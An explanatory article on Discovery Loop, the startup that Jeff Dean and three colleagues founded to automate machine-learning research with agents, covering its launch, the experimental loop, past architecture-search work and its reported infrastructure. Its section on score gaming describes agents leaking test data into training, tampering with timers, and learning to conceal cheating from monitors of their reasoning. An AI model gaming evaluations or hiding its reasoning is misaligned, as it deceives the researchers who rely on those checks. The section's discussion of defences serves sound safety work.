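# Discovery Loop's plan to automate research with AI

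## What Discovery Loop is and how it began

Discovery Loop is a company in Palo Alto, California, that is building AI systems to do research by thinking up experiments, running them, learning from the results and choosing the next ones. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals launched it in August 2026, when they left senior posts at Google. They want to automate research in machine learning first and in other sciences and engineering later. On December 2, 2026, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion from investors.

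The name refers to what the founders call the experimental loop. On its website, which went up in August, Discovery Loop describes a cycle in which someone proposes an experiment, implements and runs it, examines the results, and uses them to refine the next attempt. For example, a researcher might suspect that a language model would learn faster from a different mix of training text. She writes the code for the change, trains one small model on the old mix and one on the new, compares their scores, and uses the comparison to decide what to try next. People mostly do these steps by hand, one after another, which the founders regard as the bottleneck in science. They want AI models to take over the whole cycle and run thousands of experiments in parallel.

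This requires agents and compute. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. It can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, whereas a chatbot would only suggest the program. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models. The $1.2 billion came from a seed round, which is a company's first substantial sale of shares to investors. Seed rounds usually pay for a small team and a first product, and this one is far larger than most.

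### An idea about five weeks old

The plan was very new when the public first heard of it. In June 2026 Dean gave the commencement address at the University of Washington's computer science school, where he had earned his doctorate. According to GeekWire, he gave the graduates a list of problems worth solving that included "developing tools that accelerate scientific discovery and engineering". He did not mention a company, and there probably wasn't one yet. Dean later told WIRED that the idea had come together only in recent weeks. The journalist 鲍 reports in *谷歌“第30号员工”Jeff Dean携三位科学家集体出走，Gurley开出药方*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that Dean began to think seriously about it some five weeks before the announcement, which would be around the start of July.

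The four founders then made a set of slides and took it to a handful of venture capital firms. In August, Jordan Jacobs of Radical Ventures, one of the two firms that later led the seed round, reprinted Dean's announcement in his firm's newsletter. In it, Jacobs and Dean show some of the slides, which Jacobs says the team had presented "just a few weeks back".

Dean also described the idea in public before he revealed that a company existed. He spoke at Startup School, an event for would-be founders held by Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. *The Jeff Dean Canon*, an essay that draws on Steven Levy's account in WIRED, dates the talk to July 25, in San Francisco, before an audience of 6,000. In the part quoted on the blog of the software firm Pinggy, Dean reduced the scientific method to proposing an experiment, building what it needs, and evaluating the outcome. He said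 it was becoming possible, for more and more problems, to automate that whole loop, to run "many, many experiments", and to make "the latency of that loop extremely low", where latency is the time one cycle takes. His claims about the number of experiments and the speed of each cycle both reappear on the website that the company opened eleven days later.

### August 5

According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised on the launch, Discovery Loop launched on August 5, 2026, and is a Delaware public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. Dean announced the launch the same day in a thread of short posts.

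Little existed at the time of the thread. As Jacobs and Dean reproduce it, the founders had chosen their lead investors but still had to close the round, and their "immediate order of business" was to find an office and hire people. They then planned to start building infrastructure and models for their first domain, large-scale experimentation in machine learning, and to be their own first customers. The website also describes the systems in the future tense, as ones that "will be able to" propose experiments, run them and learn from them. These August statements give the fullest early account of the approach, but they describe a plan and report no results.

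Google announced the departures together with a change of command at Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and most of the press reported the two as a single story. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, had run it until then. He and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent company Alphabet, told staff in a pair of messages, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Hassabis would hand over daily management and become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He would also continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took charge of the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He oversees frontier research, the Gemini app and the Gemini models, Google's main family of AI models.

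Hassabis's own explanation for the move was that he felt artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, was "close at hand", and he wanted time for the big picture. 鲍 notes that a senior vice president replaced a chief executive, which suggests that DeepMind will have less room to act independently of the rest of Google.

Alphabet's shares fell on the news, closing 4.03% lower on August 5 after dropping more than 5% during the day, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Its article *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026) links the fall to Dean's exit, while Fortune's report that day (2026) mentions it in connection with Hassabis. Investors learned of both at once, so we can't tell from the share price which worried them more.

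### Why the four left

In Google's short explanation, Pichai wrote that Dean "is at a moment where he wants to try something new" and that Google was excited to support him. He named Ghemawat as Dean's partner and said Google would be a founding investor, supply cloud computing, and work with the new company on a research framework for machine learning systems. Neither message mentions Le or Vinyals.

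The omission of Vinyals is the more striking of the two, because he and Dean had been leading Gemini together. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, pointed out that both co-leads quit on the day Google named a new head for Gemini 4, the next version of the model, which was then unreleased. Hassabis assured staff that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his team and had been "for a while". 凤凰网 also relays a report, without naming its source, that Pichai had tried several times to persuade Dean and the others to stay. If that is right, the warm memo came after a failed attempt to keep them. That would not make its warmth insincere, since Google invested in the company.

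The founders' own reasons are more substantive, and Ghemawat's is technical. He explained, in remarks that 鲍 reports, that Google built its infrastructure for consumer products and advertising, and that a system built for research has very different requirements. This is plausible, because a search engine has to answer huge numbers of similar requests reliably, whereas an automated laboratory would keep launching untested jobs, many of which fail, and would have to keep track of their results. It is less clear that the founders had to leave Google to build such a system, since Google has plenty of engineers and computing power and has built specialised infrastructure before.

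Dean's argument about small teams helps to fill that gap. He made it at Stanford University two days after the announcement, in a conversation that the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reported at length in *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026). He argued that cloud computing now lets small companies rent world-class computing power that only giants used to have. A small group can then concentrate on one goal without having to coordinate a large organisation. He considers large companies better suited to building infrastructure and funding research over many years, and thinks the field needs both them and startups. Discovery Loop is something of a hybrid, since it is a small team that will get its early computing power from Google.

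Journalists have offered less flattering explanations. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, several leading researchers had already gone to competitors, and some employees had publicly resigned over an April agreement that let the US military use Google's technology. In an August 10 article, an anonymous engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google was going through "a big internal debacle" and was reorganising in response, as it generally does when something underperforms. Later that month, three current and two former DeepMind employees told Fortune (2026) that the wider run of departures was due to cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and sinking morale.

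It is doubtful that much of this applies to Discovery Loop's founders. Offers from Meta and shares in Anthropic do not explain why four people would start a company, especially one that Google has invested in. Frustration and low morale might have contributed, but the staff who described them were talking about DeepMind as a whole, and the reasons Ghemawat and Dean gave are enough to explain the decision.

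### From Stanford to the seed round

The Stanford conversation took place on August 7, at a symposium of the Asian American Scholar Forum, with Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on AI and security. It was Dean's first public appearance after leaving Google, and he joked that he had been unemployed for one second. (An article that Fortune (2026) dates to August 19 puts the talk on the previous day. That must be a slip, as 虎嗅网 had already published its account on August 8.)

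Much of the conversation was about Dean's years at Google, but he also described Discovery Loop's aims. He wanted to automate the full cycle of research, shorten each iteration, and help scientists find connections between disciplines. This last aim does not appear in the description of the loop on the August website, but it fits the advice Dean gave students at the same event. He told them it is better to skim ten papers than to read one in detail, because you want "to connect important ideas that have not yet been connected". An AI system can skim far more papers than any student, but it is less clear whether it would pick out the connections that matter.

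In the autumn, Dean discussed the subject again with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in a talk at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Reports of the talk appeared on November 8. Dean lists Li among the company's individual investors, so she was not a neutral interviewer.

Dean, who signs the December 2 post as co-founder and chief executive, devotes most of it to the investors, the hiring and the progress so far. The amount raised made the headlines, as in BNN Bloomberg's *AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026). The company had grown from four people to 43, and he reports that its agents had completed more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops". He says little about how the approach works, so readers still need the August and November statements to learn what the company means by automating research.

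Those statements don't make entirely clear what people will do once the loop runs by itself. Small (2026), in *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company*, interpreted the founders as wanting experiments "without a human in the loop". The August website supports that interpretation, since Discovery Loop promises there to automate "entire experimental loops" and to solve important problems automatically. Yet the same page invites readers to imagine "a handful of people" doing research faster and better than massive teams do today, and in December Dean wrote of systems that "enable researchers and engineers to solve more complex problems". The most natural reading of these statements together is that people would choose the problems and judge the answers while machines ran the experiments in between. The founders have not said this explicitly, and it matters because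 a tool for researchers would be a different product from a replacement for them, even if both used the same loop.

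## How an automated experimental loop works

The four-part cycle on Discovery Loop's website is too coarse to show much of what makes research hard to automate. Examining a result, for instance, means scoring it, learning from it and deciding what to try next, and a system might do one of these well and another badly. Dividing the cycle into six steps is clearer: propose, implement, run, evaluate, learn, and choose the next experiment. The company has published little about how it does each step, so most of the detail has to come from what researchers generally know about such systems.

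### The six steps

Suppose a research team wants a language model to learn faster and uses agents to search for ways to achieve this. The agent that proposes experiments needs a goal, a record of earlier attempts and its underlying model's knowledge of the field. It proposes one specific change to test, such as raising the share of computer code in the training text from 10% to 20%. The proposal might be too vague to test or might repeat an old experiment in different words.

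Dean would also have the system divide up large problems at this stage. According to 张 in *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean：AI已达初级工程师水平*, Dean predicted at Startup School that in 2027 machine learning systems would break a problem into subproblems, work on each in its own tight loop of experiments, and combine the results into an improved system. The risk is that separate improvements don't add up, for example if two changes each save memory by discarding the same data.

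Implementation turns the proposal into working code. A crash is easy to notice, but a bug that applies the change to only half of the training text is worse, because the experiment runs normally and returns a believable wrong answer. Agents also tend to go off course after 30 or 40 steps. If each step had a 2% chance of sending an agent irrecoverably wrong, it would get through 35 steps only about half the time. Dean suggested two remedies, according to 张. Developers can give the model written instructions, known as skills, that keep it to familiar procedures. They can also have several agents try different routes while another model discards those that go wrong.

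The run takes in code, data and compute, and produces a trained model and a log. Chips can fail, jobs can wait in queues, and a comparison is worthless if the new mix of text got a longer training run than the old one. Discovery Loop has said more about implementing and running experiments than about the other steps. In December, Dean wrote that the company's own tools give it "complete control" over writing experiments and code changes, and over when and where the experiments run.

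Evaluation turns all this into a score, such as how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The score means little without a baseline to compare it with. For example, when Dean and Ghemawat were speeding up some low-level software libraries earlier in 2026, they wrote a skill that had an agent measure the existing speed, improve the code, measure again and repeat. A small gain may also be luck, because training the same model twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores.

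A system can learn from a score by adjusting the numerical weights of the model that makes the proposals, by keeping the best candidates and building on them, or by recording what happened and showing the notes to the agent next time. Dean seems to have the last of these in mind at least some of the time. At Startup School he talked about retaining information from earlier problems and putting it into a model's context, the text it can see as it works. DeepTech深科技's *Jeff Dean对话李飞飞* (2026), an account of his Stanford talk with Fei-Fei Li, adds that the company is exploring how its system can accumulate experience from past experiments. Such a system could easily accumulate wrong lessons too. If the extra computer code was also cleaner than the text it replaced, the agent might credit the code for a gain that came from having cleaner data.

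Finally, the system has to choose the next experiment based on what it has learned and the remaining budget. It can refine the best result so far or try something unfamiliar. Too much refinement can keep it working on a mediocre design, while too much exploration wastes compute on ideas that are unlikely to work. The system also has to decide when to try a successful idea at a larger scale. Dean told Li that the Gemini teams ran many small experiments and carried the successful ideas into the next generation of the model. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and finding out requires an expensive large-scale test.

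### Why the outcome has to be measurable

On its website, Discovery Loop promises to solve "any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering, a claim that does not extend to every kind of research. An outcome is measurable if a program can score it automatically, so that the system can compare how well different experiments did.

Without a score, the system cannot learn from a result or rank it against the others. A person could judge each result instead, but not at the speed the founders want. At five minutes each, a thousand results would take 83 hours to read. The loop would run only as fast as people could read the results, so a problem without an automatic score does not meet the company's condition, even if people can recognise a good answer.

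Some problems meet the condition easily. Dean said at Startup School that agents can now work for days or weeks on certain tasks, such as rewriting a program from scratch in another language. The original program serves as a very clear specification, because an agent can check at any point whether its new version gives the same outputs. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no effort, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on mathematical problems that had been open for decades. A medical loop also has a measurable outcome, but it produces far fewer test results to learn from.

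The word "any" is therefore too strong. A score has to be practical to obtain and reward partial progress. A computer can check a guess at a long password instantly, but every wrong guess scores zero, so even a million failures give almost no information about where to look next. Dean was more careful in the launch thread that Jacobs reprinted, where he expected the approach to help with "important subproblems" in nearly all of the NAE Grand Challenges, fourteen engineering problems listed by the US National Academy of Engineering. That claim is more believable because a program can score the predicted efficiency of a solar cell, even though nobody can compute a score for making solar energy economical.

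At Stanford, Li asked whether a loop built on hypotheses, tests and scores would push AI research towards experiment alone. She pointed out that physics has theorists as well as experimenters, and that Newton and Einstein reached new knowledge without running large numbers of experiments. Dean saw no firm boundary between theory and experiment, and replied that an automated system could propose theories from existing data, then iterate towards ones that are simpler and explain more. This is partly right, since a program can measure how short a formula is and how well it predicts new observations, but it is harder to score whether a theory gives people a better way to think.

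The two also discussed a related problem in mathematics. AI models have begun solving problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades or longer, and Dean noted that some of the proofs run to hundreds of pages in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The check shows that a proof is correct, but people may not find an elegant idea in it. Human mathematicians often invent methods on the way to a proof that later solve other problems, and a score for correctness doesn't measure that. Dean still considered these proofs valuable, because knowing that a problem is solvable can encourage people to look for a simpler solution.

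### How much time the loop can save

In Dean's main example of the benefit, an experiment finishes at 2 a.m. and the researcher looks at the results at 8 a.m. An automated system could analyse them at once, decide what to try next and start the new run. He added that in a large project it could also combine results from different teams and save some of the time people spend coordinating.

The gain from removing the six-hour wait depends on how long the run takes. If the run takes 10 hours, the cycle lasts 16 hours with the wait and 10 without it, so it becomes 1.6 times as fast. With a one-hour run, the cycle would become seven times as fast. With a week-long run, the gain would be less than 4%.

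Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let p be the share of the original time that gets faster and s the factor by which it does. If the whole cycle originally takes one unit of time, the unaccelerated part still takes 1 − p and the accelerated part now takes p/s, so

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, p is 6/16, or 0.375. Removing the wait entirely makes s infinite and p/s zero, which leaves 1/0.625 = 1.6.

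An automated loop would shorten the researcher's work as well as the wait. Suppose the researcher spends from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. studying the results and writing the next experiment, which then runs until 2 a.m. The cycle takes 24 hours, of which 14 could be automated: the 8 hours of work and the 6-hour wait until morning. If agents did that part 20 times faster, it would take 42 minutes, and the whole cycle would be 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could only raise this to 2.4, because the experiment would still take 10 hours to run.

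Dean accepts this limit. He told Li that computers still have to finish their tasks, save the data and analyse it before the next round, and DeepTech深科技 reports that he does not find unlimited acceleration credible. The same limit applies to the faster AI responses he hopes for. At Startup School he asked the audience to imagine what they could build if models answered with a fiftieth of the delay. In the 24-hour example, cutting the agents' 42 minutes to less than one would speed up the automated cycle by only about 7%. Faster responses would matter much more in a loop whose tests take seconds.

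To go further, the company would have to shorten the run. It could train smaller models, stop unpromising runs early or spread a run over more chips. It could also replace a slow test with a quick approximation, which Dean regards as one of the keys to faster loops. He gives an example from quantum chemistry, where a standard simulation of a molecule could take all night. A neural network trained to approximate the simulation was 300,000 times faster, and a search through ten million molecular configurations that would have taken six months took about as long as lunch. A 300,000-fold speedup would cut six months to less than a minute. Amdahl's law may explain the difference, because if just 0.02% of the original time went on steps that did not get faster, those steps alone would take most of an hour.

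Running a thousand experiments in parallel tests a thousand ideas in the same 10 hours, but each idea still takes 10 hours to test, and the total compute is a thousand times that of a single run. Testing more ideas also brings diminishing returns. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

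Large batches also produce more flukes. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement in a test, then testing a thousand useless changes will produce about 50 apparent improvements, and the system has to repeat those runs to rule out the flukes. Parallel runs also can't replace a sequence in which each experiment depends on the last. Ten rounds of 100 experiments may well find a better design than one round of 1,000, because the later rounds can build on the earlier ones, but they take 100 hours instead of 10.

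### Two early loops from Quoc Le's group

Loops of this kind existed long before agents could write software. Dean regards neural architecture search as an early form of the idea. An architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections in a neural network, and people had usually designed it by trial and error. Dean gave the example of a model for reading MRI scans, where a system tries one architecture after another and keeps those that read the scans more accurately.

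Zoph and Le (2016) made the method famous with *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. They used one neural network, the controller, to design others. Their system trained each new network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, then measured its accuracy on photographs not used in training. That accuracy determined the controller's reward. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, gradually improved the controller's designs.

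The search tried 12,800 architectures, using 800 graphics processors at once. Zoph and Le later reported with two colleagues that it had taken 28 days, the equivalent of about 61 years on one processor. The best design misclassified 3.65% of the test photographs, 0.09 percentage points less than the best earlier network of a similar type. A separate search for a network that predicts text made a larger improvement, reducing perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, from 66.0 to 62.4.

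The search soon needed less computing power. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham and colleagues (2018), including Le and Dean, had the candidates share one set of trained weights, so the system did not have to train each from scratch. They reported a search that took less than 16 hours on a single processor. But *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, by Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar (2019), showed that picking designs at random could compete with the leading methods if it also used shared weights. Much of the success had apparently come from people choosing a good range of designs to search.

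Architecture search lasted mainly as a way to design efficient networks. Tan and Le (2019) used it to find the starting point for EfficientNet, a widely adopted family of image models. Most large language models, however, still descend from the Transformer, which Google researchers designed by hand in 2017. Dean said at Stanford that he had expected architectures to become more complex and varied than they did.

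Le's group also tried giving the search much more freedom. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang, So and Le searched for whole learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up the algorithm, made predictions and learned from the errors. The programs began empty. The system repeatedly picked the best of a small random sample, copied it with a random change, and removed the oldest program from the population. To limit the computation needed, it scored the programs on tiny tasks, such as telling two categories of CIFAR-10 photographs apart.

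A single processor core could score between 2,000 and 10,000 candidates a second, so a thousand cores could score hundreds of billions a day. The search needed this speed because a good algorithm could be as rare as one in a trillion. Starting from nothing, the search rediscovered linear models and then small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error. The best program reached about 84% accuracy on its main task, compared with about 82% for a simple human-designed neural network.

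No one would have used that program in practice, but the approach led to a useful one. Chen and colleagues (2023), again including Le, started from a working training algorithm instead of an empty program and searched for a better one. They found Lion, a method for training neural networks that uses less memory than the usual choice, and Google used it in its search advertising. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve later used language models instead of random changes to write new versions of a program.

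Dean sees language models as the main advance since the first architecture searches. He told Li that ten years ago, researchers had to write complicated programs to specify what the system could try. Now they can describe a goal in ordinary language and let the system design a model, run the experiment and adjust. The system can try any experiment the language model can propose.

### Can the models think of new experiments?

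Vinyals, one of the founders, says that current models are not strong at thinking of new ideas to try. If he is right, a loop could run thousands of experiments perfectly and still produce only small variations on what people already know.

One reply is that a system does not need consistently good ideas if it can recognise the few good ones. Pushmeet Kohli, who set up Google DeepMind's programme on AI for science, explained this in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*. His team's FunSearch paired a language model with an evaluator, a program that tested each suggestion to separate hallucinations from real insights. AutoML-Zero illustrates this even better, because its random changes contained no insight and still led to neural networks. But it needed billions of tests, and the quality of the ideas matters more when each test takes more machine time.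 At 10 hours per candidate, even the 12,800 tries of the original architecture search would take 128,000 hours.

Kohli (2026) replies more boldly that DeepMind's AlphaGo proved AI could go beyond human intuition when it beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, with moves such as "move 37" that defied centuries of human wisdom. The move was certainly new to the people watching, but Go has fixed rules, a limited set of legal moves and an unambiguous winner, so AlphaGo could practise against itself for millions of games. A researcher often has to think of an option that is not given in advance. The recent mathematical results are better evidence, because a proof can require a construction that nobody has thought of, though mathematics also has the advantage of easy and reliable checking.

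Dean's answer is partly to leave the largest choices to people. He told the Startup School audience that the scarce skill would be taste, meaning knowing which problems to give the agents, and that models are not necessarily good at it. This does not fully answer Vinyals's point, because solving a chosen problem still requires ideas to try, and a person who had to supply all of them would become the bottleneck again. Dean also hopes the system will find connections between disciplines, which would come closer to answering Vinyals, but DeepTech深科技 rightly treats that as untested.

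### When the system games its score

A loop that picks the highest-scoring candidate may pick one that scores well for the wrong reason. An agent could raise test results by adding the test questions to the model's training data, or make a program look faster by tampering with the timer. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because if one candidate in a thousand happens to exploit a fault in the test, a search for the highest score will tend to find it. Scoring candidates with a quick approximation makes this more likely. A neural network that imitates a chemistry simulation will be wrong about some unusual molecules, and a search through ten million molecules will favour those whose quality the network overestimates.

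Agents may also have picked up a habit of chasing scores in earlier training, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, whether or not the developers wanted it. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game, rewarding it for points instead of for finishing the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without completing the race. We can't infer from a simple game how often a research agent would cheat, but Discovery Loop's system would grade its agents constantly, and any further training on those scores could strengthen the habit.

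Engineers can look for signs of cheating in the agents' written reasoning, but penalising what they find there can backfire. If training penalises a model for writing that it will copy the answers from the test file, the model might learn to stop copying them. It might just as well learn to copy them without mentioning it, in which case the engineers would lose their warning.

Better defences include keeping the scoring program and some of the test data where agents cannot reach them, repeating winning experiments from scratch, and checking the best results of a quick approximation against the slow test. Engineers can also read the agents' reasoning for warning signs without training on it. Neither Discovery Loop's August website nor Dean's December post specifies which of these defences the company uses. People would probably also have to inspect the few results that the company most wants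 to build on, which would bring back some of the overnight waiting for those experiments.

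## The software it has built and the progress it reports

Most of what Discovery Loop has revealed about its own software is in two sentences of the December post. Dean writes there that the team organised its work around custom infrastructure "within the first several days" after the launch, and he lists four tools: a version control tool, a distributed file system, a cluster scheduler and a coding harness. The company has not published a design for any of them. Dean describes each in a few words and the August website mentions none of them, so outsiders can only infer their purpose from the problems ordinary tools would run into.

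Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* that the company says it built the tools within days. It could plausibly have built early versions that quickly, since the founders had built similar systems at Google and could have agents write much of the code. Reliable versions are less plausible because a file system, for example, has to survive a machine dying halfway through saving a file, and engineers usually discover the worst faults of that kind only after months of heavy use. Dean's wording could describe tools that the team started in August and has been repairing since.

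### Four tools for running experiments

A version control system records every change to a body of code, lets people work on separate copies and merges their changes afterwards. The most popular one, Git, works well for teams whose members each make a few changes a day. But the number of pairs whose edits might clash rises from 45 with ten engineers to 499,500 with a thousand agents. Merging can also cause delays. If changes join the main copy one at a time, and each needs a ten-minute test first, only 144 can join in a day. Large software companies get round this by testing changes in batches, but when a batch fails, someone has to split it up to find the faulty change.

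A research team will abandon most of the changes its agents try, but the agents can learn from a failed attempt only if they can find out exactly which code, data and settings produced it. Dean claims control over how agents and people write experiments and code changes. With its own system, the company could record the idea behind every change, the agent that wrote it and the score it received, but Dean has not said whether it does.

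The distributed file system stores data across many machines and presents it to programs as a single collection of files. Thousands of experiments might read the same training data at once, and each also saves checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model that let a run resume after a crash. A checkpoint for a model with a billion weights typically takes up about 12 gigabytes, so a thousand such runs saving once an hour would write 288 terabytes a day. Agents also produce huge numbers of small files, such as logs and copies of code, which can overwhelm the part of a file system that tracks where everything is. Dean does not mention any control that comes specifically from the file system, but it would presumably let the company decide which checkpoints to keep, how to share data without copying it, and which files an agent may not open, including the answers to its tests.

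Dean's claim to control "when and where our experiments run" is about the cluster scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines. Suppose agents submit 500 experiments, each needing eight chips for ten hours, to a cluster of 1,000 chips. Only 125 can run at once, so the last results arrive after 40 hours. A person planning 500 runs would probably consider which mattered most, and her colleagues would complain if she took over the cluster for two days. An agent has no such restraint unless someone builds it in. Ordinary schedulers can enforce priorities and quotas, but they generally don't take into account what an experiment is for. A scheduler with access to scores during a run might stop a hopeless experiment after an hour and give its chips to a better one. It could also make sure that two programs being compared for speed ran on identical machines.

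A coding harness is the software around a model that lets it read, change, run and test code. Many are designed for one person working with a few agents, answering their questions and reading their changes. If a thousand agents each asked one question an hour, each of Discovery Loop's 43 staff would have about 23 to answer. The agents would also duplicate work, because copies of the same model tend to produce the same ideas. Dean describes the company's harness as "organized around collaboration", which could mean that agents can see one another's work, that several people can direct the same agents, or both.

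The harness is also the obvious place to handle agent failures. According to 虎嗅网's *Jeff Dean：AI竞争正从模型规模转向系统组织智能* (2026), an account of Dean's July talk at Startup School, developers of long-running agents can borrow from the design of distributed systems, and a common framework may eventually handle failures and recovery for the agents. When a machine in a distributed system fails, another resumes its work from the last saved point, and the programmer need not notice. In the same talk, Dean extended the idea to chips. Chip designers have assumed for 60 years that transistors must be extremely reliable, but he asked, as 张 reports, whether one could build a system from transistors that failed 20 times a day if the layers above them caught the errors.

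Agents that fail are harder to handle than broken machines, because a dead machine stops responding, while an agent that has misunderstood its task will often carry on and report success. Redundancy helps only if the agents make different mistakes. If three agents each have an independent 10% chance of a wrong answer, a majority of them will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If they all run on the same model and misread an instruction in the same way, the figure stays at 10%.

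Dean says the four tools together allow the company "to automatically improve our systems based on the resulting observations". For instance, the scheduler's records might show that experiments spend a fifth of their time waiting for data. An agent could then rewrite part of the file system, measure the wait again and keep the change if the wait was shorter. This is a sensible first use of an automated loop, because waiting times are easy to measure. It is also risky, because a bad change could corrupt every experiment that relies on the file system, including the one testing the change.

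The company may not have needed to build everything itself to get this. Git and several widely used schedulers are open source, so agents could modify those too. The best argument for writing new software is probably that agents can more easily understand and change a small program designed for one purpose than a large one with 20 years of features that nobody at the company uses. But a team of 43 then has to maintain its own versions of tools that other firms get free. The "complete control" Dean describes is also limited to the software. Google said in August that it would supply cloud computing, and a customer who rents machines does not control the chips, the buildings or the underlying network.

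### How people and agents share the work

In his autumn talk with Li at Stanford, Dean described a framework in which people and agents work together. His July talk suggests how they might divide the work. According to 虎嗅网's summary, engineers would increasingly define the problem, design feedback on the agents' performance, and send the agents off to do the work. 刘佳 (2026) reports in *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that humans and AI will propose new research ideas jointly in the first stage, and that the company wants to automate more of the process in the long run.

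Experts can also contribute their knowledge of how the work is done. Dean strongly emphasizes context engineering, which means giving a model the right information, tools and instructions for a job. According to 虎嗅网, this involves writing down an expert's working steps, tools and standards for checking results, so that a general model becomes reliable at a narrow task. A battery chemist, for example, knows that traces of water in an electrolyte can ruin a test. If she writes down how to check for it, the agents can discard the spoiled results instead of learning from them, and she does not have to look at each one.

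Dean thinks context engineering is a good opening for small teams. Training a large model takes enormous resources, but according to 张, Dean told the Startup School audience that context engineering requires only paid access to a model such as Gemini, plus a team's own systems for finding information and using tools. Discovery Loop is doing more than that, since its agents also work on "our models". Its website said in August that it would use "frontier AI models" but didn't name any, so it isn't clear how much of the system's ability comes from other companies' models and how much from its own.

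Dean aims to make domain experts, such as that chemist, 20 to 50 times as productive. This target is very demanding if it means doing the same work in less of the expert's time. Work that used to fill her 40-hour week would have to take two hours with a 20-fold gain, or 48 minutes with a 50-fold gain. The hours that machines spend on experiments would not count, because she could be doing something else. But she would have to choose the problem, correct the agents and decide whether to believe the answer within that time.

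The target would be much easier to reach if productivity meant the number of experiments per expert, but reaching it would be less valuable because testing more ideas brings diminishing returns. If an expert ran 20 times as many experiments, her best result would improve, but by far less than a factor of 20.

### What 5,000 loops could mean

In the talk with Li, reported on November 8, Dean said about 20 improvement loops were then running. On December 2 he wrote that the company "now has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops". BNN Bloomberg and Stanciuc repeated the second figure that day and attributed it to the company, so their articles do not independently confirm it.

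The average was about 42 loops a day over the 119 days from the launch to December 2, but the company has not defined a loop. It might be a single round of changing code and measuring the result, as when Dean and Ghemawat had an agent speed up software libraries, or a whole project in which agents spend a week rewriting a program.

The amount of work in 5,000 loops depends on what counts as a loop. If a loop is one experiment, Zoph and Le's 2016 architecture search did more than twice as many in a single project, testing 12,800 candidate networks. AutoML-Zero could score 5,000 tiny programs on one processor core in less than three seconds. If a loop is a three-day agent project, 5,000 of them would amount to 41 years of continuous work.

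The November figure helps narrow this down. In any process that runs steadily for long enough, the average number of jobs in progress equals the number finished per day multiplied by the average job length in days, a rule known as Little's law. With 20 loops in progress and 42 finished a day, the average loop would last 20/42 of a day, or a little over 11 hours. That is about the length of an overnight training run, so the two figures are compatible even if both count the same thing. Three-day loops fit badly, because at 42 a day the company would have needed about 126 of them running at once.

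The two figures may also count different things. In November, Dean may have meant 20 continuing efforts, such as one to speed up the file system and another to find a better training method, while the December figure may count every iteration of each effort. Each effort would then have averaged 250 iterations, or about two a day since the launch. This seems slightly more likely, though it is only a guess from his wording. In December, Dean writes of agents working on "many different aspects" of the models and infrastructure, as well as "subproblems for future directions", which sounds like a modest number of targets with many attempts at each.

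A third possibility is rapid growth. The company was hiring and building throughout the period, so it probably ran far fewer than 42 loops a day in August and more in November. At the extreme, if it ran nearly all of them after November 8, it would have averaged about 208 a day. If it still ran 20 at a time, each would have lasted a little over two hours.

It is unclear on any of these readings how close the company has come to running the "thousands of experiments" in parallel that it promised on its website in August. Twenty loops would run only 20 experiments at once if each ran one at a time, but could run thousands if each launched a hundred or more. Dean writes that the company is "already running experiments at a scale on par with much larger organizations", but he does not name those organisations or give the number of experiments or the amount of compute.

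We also can't tell from the count how automated the loops are. Forty-two a day is about one for each of the 43 employees, and would have been about two each when the staff was half that size. Dean calls the loops automated, and there is no particular reason to doubt him, but at that rate people could have set up every loop and checked every result by hand.

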